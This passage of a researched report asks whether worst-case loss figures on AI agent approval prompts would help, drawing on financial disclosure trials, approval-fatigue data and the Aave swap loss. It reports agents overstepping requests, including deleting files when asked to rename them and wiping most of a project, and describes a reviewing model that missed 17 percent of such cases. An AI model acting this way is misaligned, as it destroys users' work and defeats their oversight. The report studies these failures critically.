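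The experiment shows that people invest more after reading about the benefits of investing. It doesn't show that the warning had put them off, because every group saw it. TISA argues that the new sentence corrects a misunderstanding, since many people overestimate the chance of losing money on shares. Some evidence supports this. Earlier research had found that women were more likely than men to overestimate the risk, and highlighting long-run returns raised the amount women invested by 21 percent, compared with 7 percent for men. But a persuasive sales message could produce the same pattern. By TISA's figures, UK shares beat cash over five years about 76 percent of the time, so the word "usually" leaves out a roughly one in four chance of doing worse than cash.

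In April 2026 the Investment Association, which represents UK fund managers, published a review of these warnings. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, had commissioned it, according to Thomas in *Are ‘ineffective’ investing warnings holding your money back?*. The association concluded that phrases such as "capital at risk" put off many savers, while others ignore them. In a foreword, the financial services minister, Lucy Rigby, blamed "a culture of too much risk aversion" for harming household finances, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK investment group calls for reform of retail risk warning rules* (2026). The government wants people to move savings from cash into shares, partly to help the economy grow, so it has an interest in the review's findings, as fund managers do.

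The FCA supported the review, and in its guidance, *Risk warnings for mainstream investments*, it asks firms to describe the relevant risks fairly and clearly alongside the benefits. This is consistent with the regulator's earlier research. An investor could lose everything in either a start-up or a global fund, but that is common with the start-up and extremely unlikely with the fund. The same warning can therefore correct an investor's optimism about a start-up but make another investor more pessimistic about a fund.

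A survey for the review by the Wisdom Council (2026), a consumer research company, found signs of that pessimism. It asked 1,010 savers and investors about "Capital at risk" and a line about past performance. When they picked the main messages from a list, 38 percent chose "I may lose everything". Each person then saw one of three alternatives, and between 21 and 25 percent chose that message.

But making people less afraid of losing everything didn't always make them more willing to invest. The shortest alternative warned only that growth isn't guaranteed and investments can fall as well as rise. Of those who saw it, 20 percent agreed they would start investing, compared with 23 percent for the original warning. The figures were 30 and 31 percent for the two alternatives that mentioned long-term growth or savings. As in TISA's experiment, the improvement seems to come from describing the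 benefits, not from softening the warning. The survey measured intentions, and everyone saw the original warning first, so the comparisons are rough.

Vanguard's *Building consumer confidence* (2026) reports that the fund company tested a new warning on people opening a real ISA, a tax-free account. For two months, from November 2025 to January 2026, half of them saw the existing text near the end of the sign-up process. The other half saw a longer version, with the part about investment performance moved to the page where they chose funds. The new version reduced the number of people who abandoned the process by 23 percent.

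How many more people the change keeps depends on how many normally give up, which Vanguard doesn't report. If 50 of every 100 people used to give up, the change would keep 11 or 12 more, but if only 10 did, it would keep 2 or 3 more. Vanguard also changed the wording and the position together, so the test can't separate their effects. Vanguard paid for and ran the test itself, and didn't publish how many people took part.

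The new text also described losses more gently. The old one warned that "you might get back less than invested". The replacement said that an investment may at times be worth less than at the start, then promised that people who stay invested will have more time to ride out the ups and downs. This presents losses as temporary, which is often but not always true for a broad fund. The test measured whether people finished signing up, so it can't show whether they understood the risks or later regretted the decision.

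Another live trial had a result in the same direction. The investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown and the University of Nottingham tested warnings that explained the risks and possible rewards over time. Existing clients opened 23 percent more share-based ISAs and new investors opened 8.7 percent more, according to GrowthInvest's *Stocks & Shares ISAs receive more love*. *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior*, the registration of what is probably the same trial, also lists the amount people invested as an outcome. That would be more informative than the number of accounts, since a new account can hold £50 or £20,000.

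### Consequences for harmful and legitimate requests

Recommendations to the friend with the house deposit can be roughly compared to approvals of an agent's requests. Recommending crowdfunding to someone who needs the money soon resembles approving a harmful request. Recommending shares resembles approving a legitimate one, but less closely, since shares aren't ideal for that friend either. On this reading, the plain new text reduced the unsafe approval rate from about 79 to 65 percent and left the legitimate approval rate at about 93 percent or slightly higher.

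A designer would want that pattern, but the FCA's researchers achieved it by deciding in advance which product deserved the strong warning. When every risky product had one in the 2020 experiment, people turned away from shares but not from mini-bonds. An agent that showed "You could lose all your money" on every order might similarly lead the shop to turn down some good orders without stopping the worst ones.

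The industry trials suggest that people might approve more legitimate actions if the warning also mentioned the benefit. The shop's warning might read, "This saves $40, and you could lose $200." But the trials covered only mainstream investments. A sentence about likely savings could also make a fraudulent supplier more appealing, and if the agent writes it, the claim may come straight from that supplier's website.

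A worst-case figure has one advantage over all of these warnings, because it changes with the order. It would be about $12 for the travel insurance and $28,800 for the twelve-month bottle contract, whereas the words "all your money" would be the same for both. If people respond to the size of the number, a figure could discourage them from approving the contract but not the insurance, even when it appears on every prompt.

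## Tests of disclosures that state an amount of money

Economists and regulators have tested several disclosures that state an amount of money. Three well-documented examples are the total fees on a payday loan that the borrower keeps renewing, the highest monthly payment a mortgage can reach, and the amount an investor might get back in a very bad market. None of these amounts is exactly a worst-case loss, and none of the tests involved an AI agent.

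A dollar figure on an approval prompt can fail to change a decision in three ways. The shop owner might approve the twelve-month bottle order without noticing the $28,800, or notice it but mistake it for the price of a single delivery, or understand it and approve anyway. Tests therefore need to measure noticing, understanding and acting separately. People can also act without understanding, for example by backing out because a number looks large when they don't know what it refers to.

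### Payday loans: adding up the fees

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. In 2008, US lenders typically charged $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, and a borrower who couldn't repay could renew the loan by paying the fee again. At $15 per $100, a $300 loan cost $45 for two weeks. After three months of renewals, the borrower had paid $270 in fees and still owed the $300.

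Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested ways of pointing this out at 77 stores of a large US lender. Staff normally handed over the cash in a company envelope. On randomly chosen days they used envelopes printed with one of three messages:

- the fees in dollars for keeping a $300 loan for two weeks, one month, two months or three months, rising from $45 to $270, next to the cost of the same debt on a credit card, which rose from $2.50 to $15
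- the annual interest rate, 443 percent, next to typical rates for a credit card (16 percent), a car loan (18 percent) and a subprime mortgage (10 percent)
- a simple picture of how many times people usually renew a loan before paying it off.

The researchers asked 6,538 borrowers to take part, and 1,441 agreed. They then used the lender's records to track how often these people borrowed over roughly the next four months. The table gives the results of the main analysis. The loan share for each of the three messages is the ordinary envelope's share minus that message's estimated effect.

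| Envelope | Pay periods with a loan | Change from ordinary envelope | Change in amount borrowed per pay period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 54.2% | | |
| Fees in dollars | 48.3% | −5.9 points | −$55 |
| Annual rate | 50.7% | −3.5 points* | −$38 |
| Usual number of renewals | 50.5% | −3.7 points* | −$28 |

*Too small to distinguish from chance.

Showing the dollar total reduced borrowing by about 11 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is a reduction of 1.4 to 10.4 percentage points. The amounts in the last column come from a model that accounts for the many pay periods without a loan. A simpler model gave smaller reductions.

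The 2.4-point gap between the dollar and percentage messages could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that dollars work better. When Bertrand and Morse compared later borrowing with only the previous year's records instead of the full history, the two effects were almost identical, at 5.0 points for the dollar total and 5.1 for the annual rate.

Bertrand and Morse suggest several reasons why the dollar total might have worked. A $45 fee can seem too small to worry about each time, and people may never add the fees up. The credit card figures gave borrowers something to compare the cost with. Looking three months ahead may have made it harder to put off repaying. The researchers combined these ideas to make the message as strong as possible, so they can't say which one mattered.

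A phone survey supports the explanation about adding up fees. Of 185 participants, about 40 percent said they didn't know what it cost to borrow $300 for three months. Of those who gave an answer, only about 30 percent were correct, and most of the wrong answers were the fee for a single pay period. A shop owner who reads "$2,400" on an order that repeats every month could similarly mistake one month's charge for the total.

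The survey was too small to compare people who received different envelopes, and the researchers didn't measure whether borrowers read the messages. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour changed, but not how many people noticed or understood the figure. If only half of the borrowers read the envelope, the average effect on those who read it would be nearly 12 points.

Borrowers got the envelope after signing for the loan, so the message could affect only later loans, whereas an approval prompt can show the figure when the owner can still refuse. The estimated effect of the dollar total grew from 3.5 points in the next pay period to 6.4 in the one after, perhaps because people needed time to save enough to repay. Borrowers could also keep the envelope in view for weeks, while a prompt disappears once the owner responds.

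Some borrowers could have moved to other lenders, whose records the researchers didn't have. The effect was just as large in areas with two or fewer competing stores, though only 311 participants lived there. A bigger worry is that the lender cooperated with the experiment. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) notes that the experiment held the lender's behaviour fixed, which limits how well the result applies elsewhere. Without that cooperation, staff who were losing business might tell customers to ignore the message. Similarly, a company that earns a commission on an agent's purchases would have a reason to show the worst-case loss in small grey type.

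It is also unclear whether everyone who borrowed less was better off, since a payday loan can pay for the car repair that gets someone to work. Bertrand and Morse leave open whether the borrowers who didn't respond to the disclosure were already choosing sensibly or needed a stronger message. If we treat each loan as an approval, the total number of approvals fell, but nobody knows how many of the prevented ones would have been harmful.

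### Mortgages: the highest possible payment

The first monthly payment on a variable-rate mortgage can be a poor guide to the largest one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, tested two pairs of such loans when it redesigned its mortgage forms. In the simpler pair, each loan was for $121,000 over 30 years, with a rate capped at 9 percent. The monthly payments below are calculated from the loan terms and exclude taxes and insurance.

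| | Loan A | Loan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting rate | 3.75% | 3.375% |
| Rate can first change after | 7 years | 3 years |
| Starting payment | about $560 | about $535 |
| Highest possible payment | about $885 | about $905 |

Loan B looks cheaper at first, but its payment can rise further because the rate can reach 9 percent while more of the debt is unpaid. Borrowers can't see this from the starting payments, just as the shop owner can't see the twelve-month commitment from the price.

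Borrowers receive the CFPB's Loan Estimate after applying and a matching Closing Disclosure before they sign. The Loan Estimate states whether the payment can rise and gives details. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports a test of both forms with 858 people in 20 US locations. About half used the new forms, and the rest used the forms they were meant to replace. In a quiet room, with the documents in front of them, participants chose between two loans and then answered questions about them.

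| Question | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of the two loans has the highest total monthly payment? | 36.9% | 73.0% |
| The same question, variable-rate loans only | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| What is the highest possible payment of principal and interest? | 14.5% | 43.0% |
| The same question, variable-rate loans only | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| What is the loan amount on the closing form? | 43.9% | 86.7% |
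| What are the estimated closing costs? | 86.2% | 46.3% |

The first row overstates how much the new form helped with variable rates. Most of the gain came from fixed-rate loans, whose total payment can also change, for example when a period of interest-only payments ends. With the old forms, only 13.1 percent of people with fixed-rate loans correctly answered an earlier question about how the payments would change. The researchers told those who got it wrong to skip the question about the highest payment, and counted the skipped question as wrong.

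Even with the new forms, more than half of the participants couldn't give the highest possible payment of principal and interest. They were much better at finding the loan amount on the same closing form, so failing to read the form doesn't fully explain their mistakes. A maximum is harder to understand than a plain amount because it describes something that may never happen. Recent experience with a mortgage made little difference. With the new forms, 43.5 percent of people who had recently bought or refinanced a home gave the correct maximum, compared with 42.5 percent of the others.

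In the test in the last row, the new form had a large heading for the cash due at closing, with the closing costs beside it in smaller type. The share of people who could find the closing costs fell by almost 40 percentage points. The CFPB revised the layout and tested it again before issuing the final forms. Showing a worst-case loss in large type might make the price harder to find, or lead the shop owner to mistake the loss for the price.

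The test doesn't show whether the maximum payment influenced which loan people chose. Its designers deliberately made neither loan in a pair clearly better, so they didn't judge the choices. They asked people to explain their decision but analysed only how many reasons each person gave, which averaged 3.09 with the new forms and 2.68 with the old ones. A higher count isn't evidence that people considered the maximum payment or made a better choice.

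The tests also didn't measure whether people would notice the amount on their own. A question such as "What is the highest possible payment?" tells people what to look for, and nobody asks the shop owner that question before the approve button appears. Kleimann Communication Group acknowledges that it isn't clear whether the results would hold in a noisy, distracting setting. The results may therefore be close to the best that readers could do with these forms.

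### EU investments: the stress scenario

The European Union requires sellers of packaged investments, such as funds and some insurance products, to give small investors a key information document of up to three pages. The version in force in 2020 included a table of what the investor might get back in four scenarios, called stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable. The stress scenario shows the result in extreme market conditions, but an investor could get back even less, so it isn't the worst case. The reader also has to calculate the loss, which is €4,000 if the table shows €6,000 back on a €10,000 investment.

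DevStat's *Consumer testing services* (2020), a study for the European Commission, tested this table and several alternatives online with 7,684 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Participants chose between pairs of products in which to invest an imaginary €10,000 and answered questions about them. One question asked which statement best described the stress scenario. Among people who saw the existing table for a fund, 25.7 percent answered correctly, 43.5 percent chose a wrong statement and 30.8 percent said the information wasn't clear. For structured products, whose returns follow a set formula, 29.4 percent answered correctly.

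The main alternative replaced the stress scenario with the minimum the investor could get back. It also showed how many times out of 100 the result would fall below each of the other three amounts. Another version added a graph of the fund's past performance.

| Funds | Existing table | Minimum and likelihoods | With past performance added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the better fund | 72.3% | 75.1% | 73.3% |
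| Knew which fund guaranteed their money back | 24.0% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| Knew how often the result would beat the favourable scenario | 13.7% | 22.9% | 22.7% |

The existing table didn't contain the likelihoods, so the 13.7 percent who answered correctly were guessing or got the answer in some other way. DevStat concludes that only about 9 percent of participants understood the likelihoods well enough to use them. Printing the probability next to a worst-case figure may therefore do little to fix the figure's main weakness.

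The question about guaranteed money is the closest to a question about the worst case. The share of people who answered it correctly was 8 percentage points higher with the alternative table, which stated a minimum. Stating the minimum may have helped, but the table also added likelihoods and left out some intermediate dates. Two-thirds of its readers still got the answer wrong or said it wasn't clear.

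The versions made no clear difference to which fund people chose. The table with the minimum scored 2.8 points higher, but the 95 percent interval, calculated from the number of people who saw each table, runs from about 1 point lower to 6 points higher. The European Supervisory Authorities (2020), the EU's financial supervisors, concluded that participants generally made good decisions whichever table they saw. But with only two funds to choose from, a person guessing at random would be right half the time. If everyone either recognised the better fund or guessed, a score of 73 percent means about 46 percent recognised it.

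More people chose the better fund than could explain the stress scenario, so some may have decided by comparing other amounts in the table. DevStat can't show how much the euro amounts helped, because every version included them. Measuring that would have required a separate group given only a verbal warning, such as the British "You could lose all your money".

The test also provides little evidence about whether people notice a disclosure. DevStat removed 4,678 people who finished in less than 30 percent of the median time and recruited others to replace them. This makes sense for a test of understanding, but people who rush through a document may be most like a shop owner approving an order between customers.

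In September 2021 the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) changed how firms calculate and present these scenarios, so DevStat's percentages for the existing table apply to an older version of the document.

### How far each figure got

| | Noticed | Understood | Changed the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payday fees in dollars | not measured | not measured for each envelope | later borrowing fell by about 11 percent |
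| Highest mortgage payment | not measured separately | 43.0% could state it with the new form, 14.5% with the old ones | not measured |
| EU stress scenario | not measured | 25.7% for funds, 29.4% for structured products | no clear change when another table replaced it |

Only the payday experiment, which involved real customers making real decisions, found that stating a sum of money changed what people did. None of the tests compared a sum of money with a verbal warning, and the one comparison with a percentage was inconclusive. The evidence that a sum of money works better than other wording is therefore weak, even where stating the sum seems to have worked.

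The payday message may have done better partly because it was simpler. The EU table for funds gave twelve possible amounts, covering four scenarios at three dates, while the payday envelope showed only that a cost kept growing. An approval prompt could be simpler still, with just one amount for the order.

How certain the loss is may matter even more. A borrower who keeps renewing is certain to pay the $270, whereas the stress scenario describes a market that may never occur. The twelve-month bottle contract resembles the payday loan, because the shop will owe the $28,800 unless something changes. The $2,400 that a dishonest supplier might steal is more like the stress scenario. The payday result therefore supports showing the total cost of a commitment more strongly than it supports showing an unlikely loss.

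## Approval prompts and loss warnings in everyday use

Participants in the mortgage and investment tests were given one disclosure at a time and asked to read it. Someone working with an AI agent may answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon while trying to finish something else. Most of the evidence on how people handle these prompts comes from coding agents, whose prompts rarely involve a sum of money. This evidence can show how little attention people might give a worst-case figure, but not how they would respond once they read it.

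### What a 93 percent approval rate means

By late March 2026, Anthropic had reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93 percent of permission prompts. It attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97 percent. Neither article explains how Anthropic measured the rate. It may have risen because users were more fatigued, because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or because Anthropic changed its method.

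Either number sounds like proof that people approve without looking, but most of the requests may deserve approval. At its default settings, Claude Code asked before every file write and every shell command, meaning a typed instruction to the computer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic itself thinks most of these requests are safe and routine. Suppose that 10 requests in every 1,000 are harmful, and that two people each approve 970 of them:

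| | Careful reader | Careless reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harmless requests approved | 970 of 990 | 960 of 990 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Two people can have the same overall approval rate even if one approves none of the unsafe actions and the other approves all of them.

Claude Code can also write out a plan and ask for approval before it starts. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. The comparison is limited because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting one may only mean that the user wants a different approach. Still, a worst-case loss for a whole plan would appear at a point where people are used to saying no.

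To measure carelessness using a request known to be harmful, Anthropic ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, and the other 86.4 percent approved it.

That is far worse than the 55 percent that Hossain and colleagues found with their plainest prompt. One possible reason is that half the requests in their study were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one harmful request among many harmless ones. But the two studies also differ in almost every other way.

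The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also using the result to argue for replacing the prompts with its own software. We therefore don't know the true rate among people working on their own projects, but the bias would have to be very large for the real level of oversight to be good when the measured rate was 13.6 percent.

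### How attention fades

In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more prompts. These figures seem to be the closest thing to a measurement of habituation, or fading attention, to agent prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the comparison doesn't establish that habituation caused the decline. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start, and ordinary tiredness would produce the same decline. Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on. Some of them may have already had the habit from years of using other software.

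In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell varied the wording and button labels of consent dialogs. People accepted more often when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which they had already learned to click through. In a 2013 field study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that people's responses depended heavily on the warning. For example, Firefox's warning about a website's security certificate took more steps to dismiss than Chrome's, and a smaller share of Firefox users went on to the site. The two browsers also had different users, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gap.

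If people learn to ignore prompts that look a certain way, they would be more likely to overlook a loss figure shown in the same box as every other prompt. They might take longer to start ignoring the figure than a fixed warning, because the number changes from one order to the next, but none of the studies of agent prompts has tested this. The kitchenware shop's owner could still get used to glancing past "worst case $180" and "worst case $240", and then glance past "worst case $28,800" too.

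People also respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent, such as permission to run any program written in Python. At some point, 62 percent of users had switched off all the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, so users in those sessions would not see a worst-case figure, however well designed.

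In August 2026 Anthropic started to make fewer prompts the default. In its auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. Prompts resume only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, although the agent can also ask the person directly for approval. Auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the testers.

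A smaller and harder test used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee asked for, and the reviewing model missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't permit an agent to overwrite the work's history. A person who reads an approval prompt at least knows what they meant to allow.

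Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where a person approved each action, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. However, users chose their mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a loss figure would be most useful for those decisions.

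### What programmers say they do

Usage data show which button people press but not what they read before pressing it. To find out, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and many of those questions allowed more than one answer.

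| Answer | Share of the 107 |
| --- | --- |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| Refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time | 22.4% |
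| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Half of the group therefore doesn't claim to read carefully. Some people look at only one part of the request, with 31.8 percent checking which file it names and 25.2 percent looking at the command or the title. One interviewee who read and approved each request by hand called the process exhausting. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all alike. A third, with three hours to deliver some work, would read nothing and just test whether the result ran.

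The 47.7 percent figure looks optimistic next to Anthropic's data. If nearly half of people read carefully, and careful reading reliably exposed a clearly dangerous command, nearly half of the testers should have refused it, but only one in seven did. The 97 percent approval rate is consistent with the figure, because careful readers would also approve a long run of harmless commands.

Several explanations are possible. Some respondents may have described how they would like to read prompts rather than how they do. Careful reading may not be enough to spot the danger. Or the testers may have cared less than the practitioners, who were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media and may have had unusually strong views about agents. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and had no logs of what people did, so the study can't settle which explanation is right.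 The two sources agree better where people admit to a fault. A third of respondents said they had become less careful, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate, and the testers refused less often as the prompts went on.

People reported looking harder at a request when the action could do more damage or when they couldn't reverse it, and a worst-case loss figure could draw attention to both. Of the 107 respondents, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant permission if the agent would only read something, and 69.2 percent were less willing if it would delete files. Interviewees distinguished between deleting something they could easily restore and making a change they couldn't undo. One said an agent had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive.

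Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings for irreversible actions. In the bottle order, the equivalent would be stating the return terms, which determine whether the loss is $360 or $2,400. But the survey asked about kinds of action, not sums of money. The word "delete" makes a file deletion look dangerous, while an order that commits a shop for a year looks like any other order. People can take the extra care they described only if they first notice that a request is unusual.

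### When agents damaged people's files

Public reports of agents misusing access to files give some idea of how often the content of a prompt was the problem. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 such reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Most came from pages where programmers report bugs. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm. The rest described an attack that would work or a weakness that could lead to harm.

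The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand to define the categories. They then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. A report could have several causes. They traced 168 to the AI model, for instance because it deleted files when the user had asked it to rename them, and 218 to the software around the model, such as a filter that blocked one deletion command but not another. User review contributed to 105:

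- in 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking
- in 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

Those two counts overlap in six reports. A different prompt wouldn't have changed the outcome in the 80, because no prompt appeared. The 31, about one report in nine, are the ones where better information on the prompt might have helped. Some of the 80 might belong with them, since Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent and uninformative prompts drive people to switch approval off. That is plausible, but they studied reports and didn't test whether clearer prompts would keep people from switching it off.

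An approval prompt can convey little about what it permits. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of commands that included checking that the file existed, making the edit and searching for the result. One option was to approve and never be asked about the editing command again. A person could reasonably want the edit without wanting to approve later edits to other files, but would have to know the command well to see the difference. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a file called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

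In either case, the worst-case loss would depend partly on backups. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss, 31 percent involved loss that was easy to fix, and 29 percent involved loss that took substantial effort to fix. In one report, a user turned off delete protection so the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

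Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, avoids the need to predict what an agent's changes will do. It holds the changes in a temporary area and lists the altered files, and the user then keeps or discards the changes. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and corrected the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where a user could still reject them. The shop owner can't try out a new supplier this way, because the only way to find out whether the bottles will arrive is to pay for them. For purchases, a prompt can offer only an estimate made in advance.

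The reports can't show how often agents damage files or how often people approve something harmful, because people post about disasters but seldom about the prompts that made them stop.

### The $50 million swap

On 12 March 2026 a person trading cryptocurrency accepted a warning of almost total loss and lost almost all of a very large sum. No AI agent was involved, but the case is relevant because it was a real purchase in which the screen showed something close to the worst-case loss just before the person approved the trade.

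The person had about $50.4 million in USDT, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, deposited with the lending service Aave. They used Aave's website on a phone to exchange it for AAVE, the service's own token. The order went through CoW Swap, a trading service where outside firms called solvers compete to fill orders. The person received tokens worth roughly $36,000, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026).

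The money was lost because the last step of the order's route was a pool of tokens worth only about $73,000 in total. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, an anonymous account of the trade, puts the pool's AAVE holdings at about 332 tokens, worth some $110 each. No payment, however large, could have bought more than that, and the order took 327 of them.

Traders call this price impact, which occurs when an order is so large compared with the supply on offer that it drives up its own price. It differs from slippage, which is a change in price between the quote and the trade. Aave's software had set a slippage limit of 1.21 percent, and the trade stayed within it. The limit gave no protection because the software measured it from a quote that was already terrible, as in the earlier token swap that lost $805 of $1,000.

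### What the screen displayed

The warning read "High price impact (99.9%)", according to The Block's report on Aave's post-mortem. The person also had to tick a box accepting a potential loss of 100 percent of the value, and Aave's records show that they ticked it by hand on a mobile device. Aave's founder described the same sequence on the day of the trade and said the trade could not have gone ahead without the tick (Kulechov, 2026).

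The screen also showed a quote in tokens for the $50 million, though accounts of the number differ. An Aave engineer, in Grabina (2026), put it at fewer than 140 AAVE, while CoW Swap's later report put it at about 329. At $110 a token, those amounts were worth about $15,000 and $36,000, so either quote meant a loss of more than 99.9%.

None of these accounts mentions a loss in dollars on the screen. The software had what it needed to show one. It could only have arrived at 99.9 percent by comparing the quote with a market price, and Rekt reports that the signed order guaranteed at least 324.94 tokens. By the formula for a token swap, leaving out fees,

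worst-case loss = $50,400,000 − (324.94 × $110) = about $50.36 million.

DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* argues that a percentage doesn't have the same effect as "you will receive approximately $35,000 for $50,000,000". The argument has some merit because "price impact" is jargon. Even Kulechov's post called the problem slippage, and Grabina had to explain that it was something else. A trader who read the warning but took it for a technicality might have stopped if it had shown a dollar amount.

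A trader who didn't read the warning would also have missed a dollar figure in it, and the phrase about a potential 100 percent loss was plain enough for anyone who did read it. Aave's record shows that the trader ticked the box, but not whether they noticed or understood the warning, and they hadn't contacted either company by the time of the post-mortems. The payday loan experiment's comparison of dollars and percentages was inconclusive, and this case doesn't settle the question either.

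### Where the two companies disagree

Both companies published post-mortems on 14 March that agree on the main events. Aave blamed the thin market and stressed that the person had accepted the warning. yyctrader's *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* quotes Aave's finding that the main cause was "the routing of a large trade through a market with poor liquidity".

CoW Swap described a series of faults in its own system:

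1. Three solvers offered quotes. The best would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, still a loss of about 90 percent. An outdated limit in the software that checks quotes rejected the better ones, so the person saw only the worst.
2. During the trade, another solver found a better route and won two auctions in a row, but never submitted the transaction. It then stopped bidding, which left a much weaker offer.
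3. Details of the order may have leaked before the trade went through, which probably helped other traders profit from it.

Rekt adds that the route rejected in the first step would have failed anyway, so fixing the outdated limit might not have saved the money. Even by CoW Swap's account, no available route offered anything close to a fair price, and refusing the trade was by far the best choice.

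The faults do affect how to read the warning. It was accurate about the quote on the screen, but the person had no way of knowing that other quotes were more than a hundred times better. A worst-case figure has the same limitation because it describes only the proposed action, not the alternatives the software didn't find or didn't show. For example, the warning "you could lose $2,400" doesn't tell an owner that a nearby supplier accepts returns.

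CoW DAO, the organisation behind CoW Swap, at first defended the warnings. In a 13 March statement quoted in Chainflip's *The $50M Swap That Exposed a Gap in DeFi Infrastructure*, it said the warnings had clearly shown that the user would lose nearly all the value. In its post-mortem a day later, it called a checkbox "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M".

### Blocking the trade by default

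Aave stopped relying on the warning and, with its post-mortem, announced Aave Shield, which blocks any swap with a price impact above 25 percent. To make such a trade, a person has to turn the protection off in the settings. BeInCrypto's *Aave Targets Swap Safety With New Feature After $50 Million Incident* quotes the company's aim of preventing "accidental confirmations", which suggests that Aave doubted whether a ticked box reflected a real decision.

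Rekt quotes Marc Zeller, who led a group that had long worked on Aave's governance, as saying that the previous version of the swap page had a hard limit of about 30 percent. Aave Labs replaced that version in December 2025 with one that lacked the limit. Zeller was in a bitter dispute with the company at the time, so his claim deserves some caution. Rekt also reports that LlamaSwap, a free trading tool from another developer, blocked the same trade.

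Some people wanted more friction instead. DeFi Rate quotes a designer who called for something stronger than a checkbox when a person is about to lose more than $100,000, and it lists typed confirmation phrases among the proposals. The FCA's trial gives little reason to expect that typing a phrase would help much, although no participant stood to lose $50 million.

The case can't show how often people go ahead despite such warnings. It became famous because someone did, while traders who see "99.9%" and back out go unreported. It does show that a prominent, accurate warning of near-total loss can fail to stop a person, even one with tens of millions of dollars at stake and no agent rushing them.

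Aave's limit works in percentages, as the warning did. It would allow a $50 million swap with a 24 percent price impact, which would lose $12 million, but block a $10 swap that would lose $3.

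## Design choices for a worst-case loss display

A designer who adds a worst-case loss to an agent's approval prompt must decide, among other things, whether to express it as a percentage or in dollars. Aave's designers faced the same choice for their limit. Most of the relevant experiments tested other kinds of disclosure, so much of the support for any one design is arithmetic or opinion.

### Which figure to show

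Take the simplest bottle order, a single purchase for $2,400 with no returns. The owner thinks there is a 2 percent chance of losing all of it and an 8 percent chance of losing $800. A prompt could show that risk in four ways:

| What the prompt shows | For this order | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case alone | $2,400 | how likely any loss is |
| Worst case with its probability | $2,400, with a 2% chance | the more likely loss of $800 |
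| Worst case beside the expected loss | $2,400 at most, $112 on average | how often a loss happens |
| Worst case as a share of the account | 12% of a $20,000 balance | how likely any loss is, and money held or owed elsewhere |

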